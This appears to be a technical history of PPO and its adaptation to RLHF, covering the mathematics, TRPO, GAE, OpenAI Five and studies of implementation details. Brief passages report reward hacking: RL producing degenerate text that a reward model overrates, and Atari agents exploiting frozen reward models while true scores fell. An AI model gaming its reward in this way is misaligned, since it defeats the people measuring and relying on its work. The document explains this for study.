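# How PPO moved from games and robotics to training language models on human feedback, and what replaced it

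## Reinforcement learning terms and how writing text becomes a decision problem

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. OpenAI published it in 2017 for simulated robots and video games. Between 2019 and 2022, its researchers adapted PPO to train language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, on people's judgments of their output. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and PPO became its default algorithm. From 2023 on, many developers moved to simpler methods, several of which still use parts of PPO.

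Reinforcement learning uses the same small set of terms to describe a robot learning to hop and a language model writing a summary. Much of the later argument over PPO is about how well those terms fit the language model.

### A robot and a summary

In reinforcement learning, an agent in some situation (the state) takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introductory tutorial, defines a policy as the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. Most policies here involve chance, and π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. The policy is a neural network with adjustable parameters θ, and training changes θ to increase the rewards.

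The robot example is the Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, a standard test problem in which a flat, one-legged figure has to hop forward by twisting its three joints. The figure is made of a torso, thigh, leg and foot. The text example comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which trained a model to summarise Reddit posts. For a nervous 20-year-old's post about a first date, the trained model's summary began "Going on my first ever date tomorrow, cycling to the beach". The model produced the summary one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time.

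| Term | Hopper | Summary writer |
|---|---|---|
| State | 11 numbers: the torso's height, plus angles and velocities | The post and the summary so far |
| Action | Three torques, each between −1 and 1 | The next token |
| Policy | A network that turns the 11 numbers into probabilities over torques | The language model itself |
| Next state | Whatever the physics simulator computes | The same text with one more token |
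| Episode | Up to 1,000 steps, fewer after a fall | One summary, up to its end-of-text token |
| Reward | A number at every step | One score for the finished summary |

The hopper earns 1 point for each step it stays upright, plus its forward speed, minus 0.001 times the sum of its squared torques. At a speed of 2 with all three joints at full torque, it earns 1 + 2 − 0.003 = 2.997 points per step. Steps are 0.008 seconds apart, so the hopper gets feedback on each joint movement almost at once, while the summary writer gets none until it has finished the summary.

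The return is the total reward from some step t onward, often with later rewards counting for less:

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent of its full value. Stiennon and colleagues set γ to 1, which means no discounting, and almost everyone who trains language models this way does the same. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, this is because the score applies to the whole response. A discount would needlessly shrink the part of the score that reaches the early tokens.

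Two more quantities complete the set. The value function V(s) is the return to expect, on average, from state s if the current policy carries on from there. Q(s, a) is the same expectation after taking action a first. The difference between them is the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose summaries that open with "Going on my first ever date" score 2.0 on average, and those that continue with "tomorrow" average 2.3. The advantage of "tomorrow" at that point is 0.3. A hopper already in full stride will collect a large return after almost any reasonable action, so the advantage subtracts the return expected from that state to measure how much better or worse the chosen action is than average.

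### REINFORCE, and why a baseline helps

The goal is to find the θ that gives the highest expected return, J(θ). Write τ for a complete episode, R(τ) for its total reward and p_θ(τ) for its probability under the policy. Then

J(θ) = Σ_τ p_θ(τ) R(τ), and so ∇J(θ) = Σ_τ ∇p_θ(τ) R(τ).

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction in which to move θ for the steepest increase. Nobody can add up every possible episode, and ∇p_θ is not a probability distribution, so sampling from it is impossible too. An identity from calculus, ∇p = p ∇log p, gets round this by turning the sum back into an average over episodes that the policy itself generates:

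∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) ∇log p_θ(τ) ]

The probability of an episode is a product of the chance of its starting state, the policy's probability for each action, and the environment's probability for each change of state. Taking the logarithm makes the product a sum. Only the policy's terms depend on θ, so the others vanish from the gradient:

∇J(θ) = E[ Σ_t R(τ) ∇log π_θ(a_t | s_t) ]

This is the basic policy gradient. It has no term for the hopper's physics, so the learner doesn't need a model of them. The learner runs the policy, records the return, and raises the probability of each action taken in proportion to that return. Since an action cannot change earlier rewards, G_t can replace R(τ) without changing the average gradient. Ronald Williams named this method REINFORCE in 1992.

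Its weakness is noise. For example, a policy might choose between two actions, A worth 11 and B worth 9, with one parameter θ that sets the probability of A to 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0, both actions have probability one half, and ∇log π is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B.

- With raw rewards, a sample of A gives 11 × 0.5 = 5.5 and a sample of B gives 9 × (−0.5) = −4.5. The average is 0.5, but a single sample misses it by 5 either way, and half the samples point in the wrong direction.
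- After subtracting 10 from each reward, A gives 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 and B gives (−1) × (−0.5) = 0.5. The average is still 0.5, and every sample now hits it.

The 10 is a baseline. Subtracting 8 would have given 1.5 and −0.5, noisier but with the same average. That holds for any baseline b(s) that does not depend on the action, because its contribution to the average gradient is

Σ_a π(a | s) b(s) ∇log π(a | s) = b(s) ∇ Σ_a π(a | s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0.

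The baseline removes all the noise here only because the example is so simple. In real training, it only reduces the noise. Using the average reward of a batch as the baseline requires the least computation. The value function is a more precise baseline, since G_t − V(s_t) estimates the advantage. PPO uses the value function and trains an extra network, called the value network or critic, to predict V. PPO also limits how far one batch of data can move the policy.

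### One action per token, or one per response

The table above treats each token as an action. This makes writing text a Markov decision process, a problem in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The alternative is to treat the whole response as a single action. The model receives a prompt, writes a response and gets a score, and the episode ends. Theorists call this a contextual bandit. The prompt is the context, and "bandit" refers to a slot machine, where each pull gives one payout.

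Whether the whole response or each token counts as an action matters for credit assignment, which means working out which actions earned the reward. Lambert gives an example with two responses that score 3 and 1. In the whole-response view, the baseline is their mean, 2, so every token of the first response gets an advantage of +1 and every token of the second gets −1. A clumsy phrase in the better response is therefore reinforced as much as the phrase that made it good, and only averaging over many samples separates them. In the token-level view, a critic predicts the final score after each token, and the advantages vary along the response. Lambert's made-up advantages for the four tokens of the better response are 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.5.

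REINFORCE, a plain policy gradient method, makes the same update whether the whole response or each token is treated as an action, provided there is one reward at the end, no discounting and one baseline per prompt. This is because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The updates differ when a critic supplies a different baseline at each token. They differ further when the critic's predictions replace some of the observed reward, as PPO usually allows, because errors in the critic then bias the update.

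The dispute is about whether a critic can learn, from a single score at the end, which tokens mattered. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) objects to the bandit view because it gives no feedback on individual token choices. *SPPO* (2026), a paper on long chains of reasoning, favors the bandit view because a critic that has to break one sparse outcome into token-level signals produces noisy ones. It treats the whole chain as one action, so the only value left to predict is how likely the model is to solve the problem.

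Standard RLHF learns its reward as if for a bandit, then optimises it token by token. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) calls this a contradiction. Earlier work on robots did not have this mismatch. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that control researchers usually assume an episode's score is the sum of the rewards for its steps, so fitting the reward to human judgments can also distribute it usefully across those steps.

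### A reward from human comparisons

A line of code computes the hopper's reward, but nobody can write one that scores how good a summary is. Stiennon and colleagues instead showed people pairs of summaries of the same post, asked which was better, and trained a reward model on the answers. The reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, r(x, y), for a post x and a complete summary y.

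Turning comparisons into scores takes an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a judge prefers response 1 to response 2 is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If the scores are 1.5 and 0.5, the difference is 1 and the probability is σ(1) ≈ 0.73. A difference of 3 gives about 0.95, and equal scores give one half. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising

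loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

averaged over all comparisons. When the person chose the summary that scored 1.5, the loss is −log 0.73 ≈ 0.31. When the person chose the other one, it is −log 0.27 ≈ 1.31, and the correction pushes the two scores toward each other and eventually past.

Lambert points out that only the differences between scores matter, because adding 100 to every score changes no probability. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Stiennon and colleagues set it by shifting the scores until the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. A score of 2 means only that the model predicts the people who did the comparing would judge the text much better than one that scored 0.

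### Measuring how far a model has moved

RLHF also requires a measure of how much training has changed a model. The standard one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q, it is the average, over samples drawn from P, of the logarithm of the ratio between each sample's probability under P and its probability under Q.

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_x P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. If a model's probabilities for two possible next words change from 0.5 each to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence of the new distribution from the old is 0.8 × log 1.6 + 0.2 × log 0.4 ≈ 0.19. Swapping the two distributions gives about 0.22. Because the order matters, the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

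Computing the KL divergence exactly would require a sum over all possible responses, which is infeasible for a language model, but estimating it takes little compute. In *Lecture 3* of the course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert describes the usual method, which is to generate a response with the current policy, look up each token's log-probability under the policy and under a frozen copy of the starting model, and subtract the second from the first. The difference can be negative for individual tokens, but the average of the response totals approaches the true divergence over many responses.

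### Where the language model differs from the game

A hopper's policy normally starts from random parameters, and its first episodes end in a fall. A language model can already write when reinforcement learning begins, because it has learned from an enormous body of text and usually from example responses as well. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows roughly 10^180 different responses of 40 tokens, but only a small fraction of them are likely under the trained model. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) found that after the first token of a response, a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model put about 60 percent of its probability on the most likely next token and more than 90 percent on the top 16. They infer that large, noisy updates, which PPO's safeguards are meant to prevent, are much less of a danger in language model training than in games. The measurement covers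 one model trained on chat data, so it may not carry over to long reasoning problems.

The transitions also differ. A learner has to find out by experiment what a given torque does to a falling hopper. Adding a token to a text has one result, known in advance, so all the randomness in an episode comes from the policy's sampling. Ahmadian and colleagues take this as a further reason to treat the whole episode as one action, since the learner has nothing to discover about the environment during it.

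The language model's reward is less reliable than the hopper's, which comes from a formula that stays exact however strangely the hopper moves. A reward model is an approximation fitted to a limited set of comparisons, and its scores are trustworthy only for text that resembles its training data. Reinforcement learning searches for whatever scores highest, including text that the reward model overrates. Lambert describes how an unrestrained search can end in degenerate or repetitive text with excellent scores. Partly for this reason, Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward for KL divergence from the starting model, to keep the policy's summaries similar to those the reward model had learned to judge.

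## 2015–2019: PPO in simulated robots and video games

OpenAI built PPO for learners that gather their own data, where one bad update can spoil the data for the next. An image classifier trains on a fixed set of pictures, so a bad update doesn't change what it sees next and does little lasting harm. A simulated hopping robot, however, generates its next batch of data by running its updated policy. If an oversized update makes it fall after three steps, the next batch will contain almost nothing about how to hop, and training may never recover. Very small updates are safer, but the robot then learns little from each batch, which takes a lot of simulator time to produce.

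Limiting the change in the parameters θ doesn't solve this, because the same small change in θ can barely affect the action probabilities at one stage of training and change them drastically at another.

### TRPO: limiting the change in behaviour

The alternative is to limit how much the probabilities themselves change. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) introduced TRPO, a method that does this.

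The batch comes from an old policy, π_old, and the learner has to predict how well a new policy would do without running it. To do so, it reweights each recorded action by the probability ratio

ρ_t(θ) = π_θ(a_t | s_t) / π_old(a_t | s_t)

and averages ρ_t(θ) Â_t over the batch, where Â_t is the estimated advantage. If an action with advantage 2 had probability 0.10 under the old policy and has 0.15 under the new one, its ratio is 1.5 and it contributes 3. This average is the surrogate objective, so called because it stands in for the true return.

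For very small changes, the surrogate and the true return rise together. For larger ones they can diverge, because the ratio corrects for the new policy's different actions but not for the different states those actions lead to. A hopper with a new gait reaches positions that the old one never visited. Schulman and colleagues proved a limit on the damage. The new policy's true return is at least what the surrogate predicts, minus C times the largest KL divergence between the two policies in any state, with

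C = 4 γ A_max / (1 − γ)²

where A_max is the largest advantage in absolute size. A learner that always maximised this lower bound could never get worse. But at γ = 0.99, C is 39,600 times A_max, and so heavy a penalty allows only minute steps.

TRPO therefore keeps the idea without the guarantee. It maximises the surrogate subject to a limit δ on the average KL divergence between the old and new policies, set to 0.01 in the robot experiments. The limit defines a "trust region" around the old policy, within which the surrogate estimates the new policy's performance reasonably well.

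To solve this constrained problem, TRPO approximates the KL divergence by a quadratic function of the parameter change. The matrix in that function has a row and a column for every parameter, so for the 33,500-parameter network that played Atari games, it would have had more than a billion entries. TRPO avoids building the matrix by using the conjugate gradient method, which needs only the matrix's product with a vector, about ten times per update. It then scales the step so that the approximate KL divergence equals δ, and shortens it if necessary until the surrogate improves and the actual KL divergence is within the limit. The team found that without this last check, the algorithm occasionally took steps that ruined the policy.

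TRPO trained simulated robots to swim, hop and walk, with five runs per task. The natural policy gradient, a similar method that fixes a penalty coefficient instead of a KL limit, never got the hopper or the walker to move forward. Taking the better of two TRPO variants on each game, TRPO beat deep Q-learning, then the best-known method for Atari, on four of seven Atari games. On Breakout, however, it scored 34 to deep Q-learning's 168.

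TRPO's complexity was a bigger drawback than its extra computation. A naive version would spend over 90 percent of its computation on the matrix products, but Schulman and colleagues calculated them on a tenth of the data, so they needed only about as much computation as the ordinary gradient.

### GAE: estimating the advantage

The surrogate needs an advantage for every action. Later in 2015, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, described the estimator that PPO would also use, known as GAE. It begins with the amount by which one step changes the critic's forecast:

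δ_t = r_t + γ V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

If the critic expected a return of 1.0 and, one unrewarded step later, expects 1.5, the action seems to have gained 0.5. GAE adds up these differences with shrinking weights:

Â_t = δ_t + (γλ) δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the estimate relies on the critic. At λ = 0, only δ_t is left. The estimate then has little noise, but any error in the critic biases the policy update. At λ = 1, the intermediate forecasts cancel and leave the observed return minus V(s_t), as in REINFORCE with the value function as baseline. Errors in the critic then cause no bias, but the estimate includes the noise from all later steps in the episode.

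For example, a three-step episode with γ = 1 might have forecasts of 1.0, 1.5 and 1.2 and a single reward of 2 at the end. The differences are 0.5, −0.3 and 0.8. The first action's advantage is 0.5 at λ = 0, 1.0 at λ = 1, and about 0.94 at λ = 0.95.

With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the weights fade over roughly 17 steps, or about a seventh of a second for the hopper. Beyond that, the estimate depends mostly on the critic.

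The team tested GAE with TRPO on a pole balanced on a cart and on simulated 3D robots. The best λ was usually between 0.9 and 0.99, while λ = 0 introduced too much bias. A two-legged robot learned a fast, stable run from the equivalent of 5.8 days of experience. When the robot had to stand up from the floor, λ = 0.96 and λ = 1 worked about equally well. All of these tasks gave the critic a reward to learn from at every step, unlike summary writing.

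### The PPO algorithm

By 2017 Schulman was at OpenAI, where he, Wolski and colleagues looked for a way to get TRPO's reliability from ordinary gradient steps. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), they objected that TRPO was complicated and didn't work with dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training) or with a single network serving as both policy and critic.

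One round of PPO goes as follows:

1. Several copies of the current policy run in parallel for a fixed number of steps. The program records the states, actions and rewards, and the probability the policy gave to each action.
2. The critic predicts the value of each state, and GAE turns rewards and predictions into advantages.
3. The program divides the batch into minibatches and takes a gradient step on each, passing through the whole batch several times. Each pass is an epoch. The policy maximises the clipped objective below, while the critic learns to reduce the squared error of its predictions.
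4. The program throws the batch away, and the updated policy collects the next one.

In the Atari experiments, eight copies played 128 steps each, producing a batch of 1,024 steps. PPO went through each batch three times in minibatches of 256, taking 12 gradient steps where a plain policy gradient method takes one. The robot experiments used ten epochs. More gradient steps mean more learning from the same experience, but after the first step the policy is no longer the one that produced the data. When Schulman and colleagues took many steps on the plain policy gradient objective, the updates were often destructively large.

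PPO's answer is the clipped objective:

L(θ) = E[ min( ρ_t Â_t , clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â_t ) ]

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer endpoint. With ε = 0.2, the range is 0.8 to 1.2.

| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped | Clipped | Minimum | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None: the objective is flat |
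| +1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Raises the action's probability |
| −1 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | Lowers the action's probability |
| −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None: the objective is flat |

In the top row, a good action has already become 30 percent more likely, and raising its probability further does not increase the objective. In the bottom row, a bad action has already become 30 percent less likely, and lowering its probability further does not increase the objective either. In the middle rows, the policy has moved the wrong way. Clipping alone would remove the gradient there too, but taking the minimum preserves it, so training can correct the mistake.

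The clip removes an incentive, but it doesn't hold the ratio inside the band. Every action's probability depends on the same network, so an update that favours one action can carry another's ratio well past 1.2. And since every ratio equals 1 at the start of a round, the first gradient step is exactly the one that an unclipped objective would give. (Language models add a difficulty of their own, because many tokens start with tiny probabilities.)

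If the policy and critic share a network, PPO combines their objectives. It can also add a small bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads probability over actions. The bonus keeps the policy from settling too early on one way of acting.

The paper also describes a version without clipping, which subtracts β times the KL divergence between the old and new policies from the surrogate. After each round, β doubles if the measured divergence is more than 1.5 times a target, and halves if it is less than the target divided by 1.5. With a target of 0.01, a measured divergence of 0.02 would double β. Unlike the KL penalty in RLHF, this one measures drift from the previous round's policy, so it doesn't limit how much the policy can change over a whole training run.

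### What the 2017 experiments found

Schulman and colleagues first compared the ways of restraining an update. They ran each method on seven simulated robot tasks in the MuJoCo physics engine, for a million steps, with three random seeds per task. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1.

Clipping with ε = 0.2 had an average score of 0.82, compared with 0.74 for the best adaptive penalty and 0.72 for the best fixed penalty. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, mainly because the score on one task, a running cheetah, fell far below the random policy's. Using one or the other clearly mattered in this set-up. The evidence for clipping over a penalty is weaker, because clipping with ε = 0.3 scored only 0.70, below the better penalties, and the paper gives no error bars for these averages of 21 runs.

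"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" next compared PPO with TRPO, the cross-entropy method (a search that uses no gradients), a plain policy gradient with an adaptive step size, and two versions of A2C, a standard actor-critic method. PPO did best on almost all of the seven tasks. The paper also used PPO to train a 3D humanoid in the Roboschool simulator to run forward, to chase a moving target, and to chase it while being hit by cubes and getting up after falls. PPO learned all three tasks, but the paper did not compare it with other algorithms on them.

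PPO didn't win outright on Atari. The team compared it with A2C and ACER on 49 games, with three runs each. ACER is an actor-critic method that stores old experience and learns from it again.

| Measure | A2C | ACER | PPO | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games with the best average over all of training | 1 | 18 | 30 | 0 |
| Games with the best average over the last 100 episodes | 1 | 28 | 19 | 1 |

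On Atari games, PPO learned faster, but ACER more often had the higher final score. ACER finished with 456 on Breakout to PPO's 275, and with about 156,000 on Video Pinball to PPO's 37,000. PPO also won some games by a wide margin, such as Kangaroo, where it scored 9,929 to ACER's 50. "Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" claimed only that PPO performed similarly to ACER on Atari and was much simpler.

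### A robot hand and a team of five

Within two years, OpenAI had used PPO on problems far bigger than these. The best-known example is OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), a game took about 20,000 decisions, compared with roughly 150 moves in Go. For each decision, the policy took in about 16,000 numbers and chose among 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions.

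The policy was a network of 159 million parameters, and a separate copy controlled each of the five heroes. It learned by playing against itself, with 20 percent of games against older versions. PPO updated the policy with ε = 0.2 and λ = 0.95, the same values as in the 2017 robot experiments, but at a larger scale. At its peak, the system used 1,536 graphics processors (GPUs) for updates alone, on batches of almost three million steps. By April 2019, ten months in, the updates had used 770 petaflop/s-days of computation, where one petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day.

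On April 13, 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. The public then played it for four days, and it won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games. That figure includes 3,140 games that human players abandoned, mostly when losing. OpenAI had simplified the game by allowing only 17 of its 117 heroes and removing items that let a player control several units at once. Fixed scripts bought the equipment for OpenAI Five's heroes.

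The OpenAI Five team wrote in a footnote that they had considered other policy gradient methods, Q-learning and evolutionary strategies early on, and that PPO was "the first to show initial learning progress". They didn't compare the methods at full scale, which would have been very expensive. OpenAI Five therefore shows that PPO can work at this scale, but it doesn't rule out the other methods.

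The project also measured how the age and reuse of data affected learning. In small-scale tests of early training, using experience from a policy about eight versions old slowed learning significantly. Using each piece of experience two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and using it eight times could prevent the policy from becoming competent at all. The final system used each piece about once, giving up much of the reuse that PPO's several epochs were designed to allow. This was partly because Berner and colleagues measured progress per update and had plenty of fresh games, whereas the 2017 experiments had a fixed budget of simulator steps.

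Long delays between action and reward were less of an obstacle than you might expect from the length of a game. A skilled agent played better after the team raised the discount factor γ so that rewards 6 to 12 minutes away still counted. But the reward also included intermediate signals, such as gathering resources and losing heroes, which the team found important for training.

OpenAI used the same training code, unmodified, for a robot hand. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) trained a policy to turn a block or an eight-sided prism in a five-fingered hand until the object matched a target orientation. The policy received a reward for reducing the angle to the target, another 5 for reaching it, and a penalty of 20 for dropping the object.

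All the training took place in simulation, where 384 machines generated about two years of experience per hour and 8 GPUs did the updates. The simulator varied friction, masses, gravity and other properties from episode to episode so that the policy wouldn't depend on any one set of physics. The critic was a separate network used only in training, so it could receive information the policy didn't have, such as the exact joint angles. The policy then worked on the physical hand, using some of the same grips and finger movements as people, though nobody had programmed them. The team reported that PPO "scales up easily and requires little hyperparameter tuning".

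### The code behind the algorithm

Most researchers used existing code for PPO. In 2017 OpenAI released Baselines, a public library of reinforcement learning algorithms. Four of the PPO paper's five authors were among the library's ten credited authors. The version of PPO that became standard is the library's PPO2 module, a second implementation of the same algorithm.

The PPO code contains many details that the original paper omits or barely mentions. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) counted nine, most of which could be added to any policy gradient method. So PPO's lead over TRPO might have come from these details rather than from clipping.

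To find out, they trained both algorithms with and without the details on three MuJoCo tasks and averaged each result over at least 80 agents. They also trained a version of PPO with the details but without the clip.

| Average reward | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the code details | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |
| TRPO with the code details | 3050 | 2466 | 1030 |
| PPO without the code details | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
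| TRPO without the code details | 2791 | 2043 | 586 |
| PPO with the code details, no clipping | 2867 | 2371 | 831 |

On Walker2d, the implementation details added 557 points to PPO's score. Switching from TRPO to PPO raised the score by 242 points with the details and lowered it by 56 without them. On Humanoid, TRPO with the details scored highest. The many people who compared standard PPO with standard TRPO were therefore mostly measuring the effect of the details.

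In the bottom row, PPO without clipping performed indistinguishably from the full algorithm on Humanoid and roughly so on Hopper, but the clipped version did much better on Walker2d, where the 95 percent confidence intervals don't overlap. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites this row as showing that the two versions perform indistinguishably, but the Walker2d result contradicts that. The comparison also favored the unclipped version, because Engstrom and colleagues searched for its best combination of implementation details and gave standard PPO the usual one.

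Their appendix suggests how PPO could manage without a clip. The best learning rate for the unclipped policy was 5 to 7.5 times lower than for the clipped one. In 2017, by contrast, the unclipped version had run at the same learning rate as the others and collapsed. The smaller steps probably limited how much the policy changed in each update, as the clip was meant to do.

Engstrom and colleagues also found that clipping does not keep the ratios in the band. On Humanoid, the largest ratio in an update regularly exceeded 1 + ε. The average KL divergence stayed small in well-tuned runs, but how it changed over training depended on whether the code details were present.

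A much larger study was more favourable to PPO. In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues at Google trained over 250,000 agents on five MuJoCo tasks, varying more than 50 design choices within one program. PPO's clipped objective outperformed the others on four of the five tasks and was among the best on the fifth. When every objective used its best settings, PPO still led on the two hardest tasks.

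The Google study did not test TRPO, so its result contradicts Engstrom and colleagues less than it seems to. The plain policy gradient, which does not limit the size of an update, was one of the weakest methods it tested. Together, the two studies support limiting how far the policy moves, but they give much weaker grounds for preferring PPO's clip to TRPO's constraint. The Google team also started from settings close to PPO2's defaults, which may have helped PPO, although nobody had tuned those defaults for the two hardest tasks.

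Andrychowicz and colleagues tested most of the nine details as well:

| Detail in the PPO2 code | What it does | Finding in the Google study |
|---|---|---|
| Observation normalisation | Rescales each input to mean 0 and variance 1 | Crucial on every task except Hopper |
| Initialisation | Sets the scale of each layer's starting weights | A much smaller last policy layer raised Humanoid scores by 66 percent |
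| Tanh activations | Uses a smooth, bounded function between layers | Best of the functions tested |
| Learning rate decay | Shrinks the steps as training goes on | Small gains on most tasks, 15 percent on Ant |
| Gradient clipping | Caps the overall size of each gradient | Small gain |
| Observation clipping | Cuts off extreme inputs | Little evidence of benefit |
| Value clipping | Discourages large changes in the critic's predictions | Harmful at every setting |

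The other two details are rescaling rewards and cutting off extreme ones. PPO2 also computes advantages once per round and then shuffles individual steps into minibatches, another practice missing from the paper. The Google team found that recomputing the advantages before each epoch worked better. They also found that several epochs were crucial for learning from limited experience, the opposite of what a team with plentiful Dota games had concluded.

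These results come from small networks and simulated bodies, and some of the details, such as normalising joint angles, have no obvious counterpart in text. But the results changed what "PPO" means. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the implementation as part of the algorithm, and Huang and colleagues (2022) listed 37 details needed to reproduce PPO's Atari results.

Implementation details can stay in use despite evidence against them. *DexWeave* (2026), which trains a humanoid robot to handle objects as it moves, still uses PPO with value clipping, six years after the Google team advised against it. In 2019, OpenAI's researchers also reused the PPO2 code to train GPT-2, a language model, on human preferences.

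## 2015–2019: Human comparisons as a reward, and early reinforcement learning on text

OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 project combined two lines of research. One trained game players and simulated robots on human judgments instead of a programmed reward. The other trained translation and summarisation models on automatic scores. The earlier projects that OpenAI built on used optimisers other than PPO.

### Learning a reward from short clips

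Nobody has a formula for a good backflip, but most people can tell which of two attempts looks more like one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, turned such judgments into a reward. The team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, couldn't ask people to score everything an agent did, because agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They trained a network, the reward predictor, to stand in for the person. Three processes ran at the same time:

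1. The policy acted, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updated it to increase the predicted reward.
2. The program chose pairs of clips of the policy's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. A person picked the better clip, called a tie, or marked the pair as impossible to compare.
3. The reward predictor trained on the comparisons collected so far.

The predictor gives a reward for every step, so the policy gets frequent feedback, unlike the summary writer. The totals for the two clips go into the Bradley–Terry formula. If they differ by 1, the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that a person prefers the clip with the higher total. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, which lowers this probability to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05 ≈ 0.71 and limits it to 0.95 for any difference.

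On eight simulated robot tasks, training on 700 comparisons per task nearly matched training on the true reward, but was less stable. With 1,400 comparisons from a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward, the policies did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, probably because the predictor also gave higher reward to behaviour that usually comes before a reward.

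Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons per game, were more mixed. The policy never got past the first level of Q\*bert, where short clips are hard to judge. On Enduro, a driving game, it scored higher than a policy trained with the same algorithm on the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. Each result with human feedback comes from a single run.

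Researchers trained a simulated hopper to do a backflip, land upright and repeat the move, using 900 comparisons that took them less than an hour.

The team had to keep collecting comparisons throughout training. When they collected them only at the start, the predictor captured just part of the true reward, because the policy later reached situations that the early clips didn't cover. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies that repeated the same moves.

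Any reinforcement learning algorithm could, in principle, maximise the predicted reward. Christiano and colleagues preferred policy gradient methods because the reward kept changing as the predictor learned, and these methods had already worked with changing rewards. They used A2C for Atari and TRPO for the robots, with mostly standard settings. They adjusted only TRPO's entropy bonus, because they expected the algorithm's trust region to allow too little exploration as the reward changed. Their paper came out in June 2017, a month before the PPO paper.

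In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues showed that learning a reward from comparisons didn't depend on policy gradients. They used a form of deep Q-learning that starts from human demonstrations, with up to 6,800 comparisons per game, most of them simulated. This approach beat pure imitation on seven of nine games. On Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which require long exploration, comparisons without demonstrations led to no progress.

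Ibarz and colleagues also froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them. In three games, the agents found loopholes, and the predicted reward rose while the real score collapsed. These reward models had been trained over a whole successful run, so a lack of skilled play in the training data does not fully explain the trouble in Pong. When people keep comparing clips during training, they can mark down an exploit soon after it appears.

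### Training text models on automatic scores

Translation and summarisation researchers already had rewards they could compute automatically. BLEU, the usual score for translation, measures how many of the output's short word sequences also occur in a human reference translation, and penalises outputs that are too short. ROUGE, the usual score for summaries, mainly measures how much of a reference summary's wording appears in the output. Both scores jump when a word changes, so they have no gradient, but policy gradient methods can still optimise them because they don't need the reward to be differentiable.

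Reinforcement learning also addressed a weakness of supervised training called exposure bias. In supervised training, a model predicts each next word of a human-written text. In use, it has to continue its own text, so an early mistake puts it in a situation it never trained on, and errors accumulate.

In 2015, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues at Facebook applied REINFORCE to translation, headline writing and image captioning in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. Starting from random parameters, REINFORCE never converged in a reasonable time, because a policy that picks among about 10,000 words at random almost never writes a sentence that earns a high reward. They therefore started from a supervised model and used REINFORCE to train only the last two or three words of each sentence, then gradually extended it to the whole sentence. A small linear predictor supplied the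 baseline.

This raised the translation score from 17.7 to 20.7 BLEU and the headline score from 13.0 to 16.2 on ROUGE-2, which counts matching word pairs. But the gains depended on the metric. The headline model trained on ROUGE scored 5.8 on BLEU, below the supervised model's 8.2, while one trained on BLEU scored 9.3. Training that raises one measure of overlap but lowers another may not improve the text.

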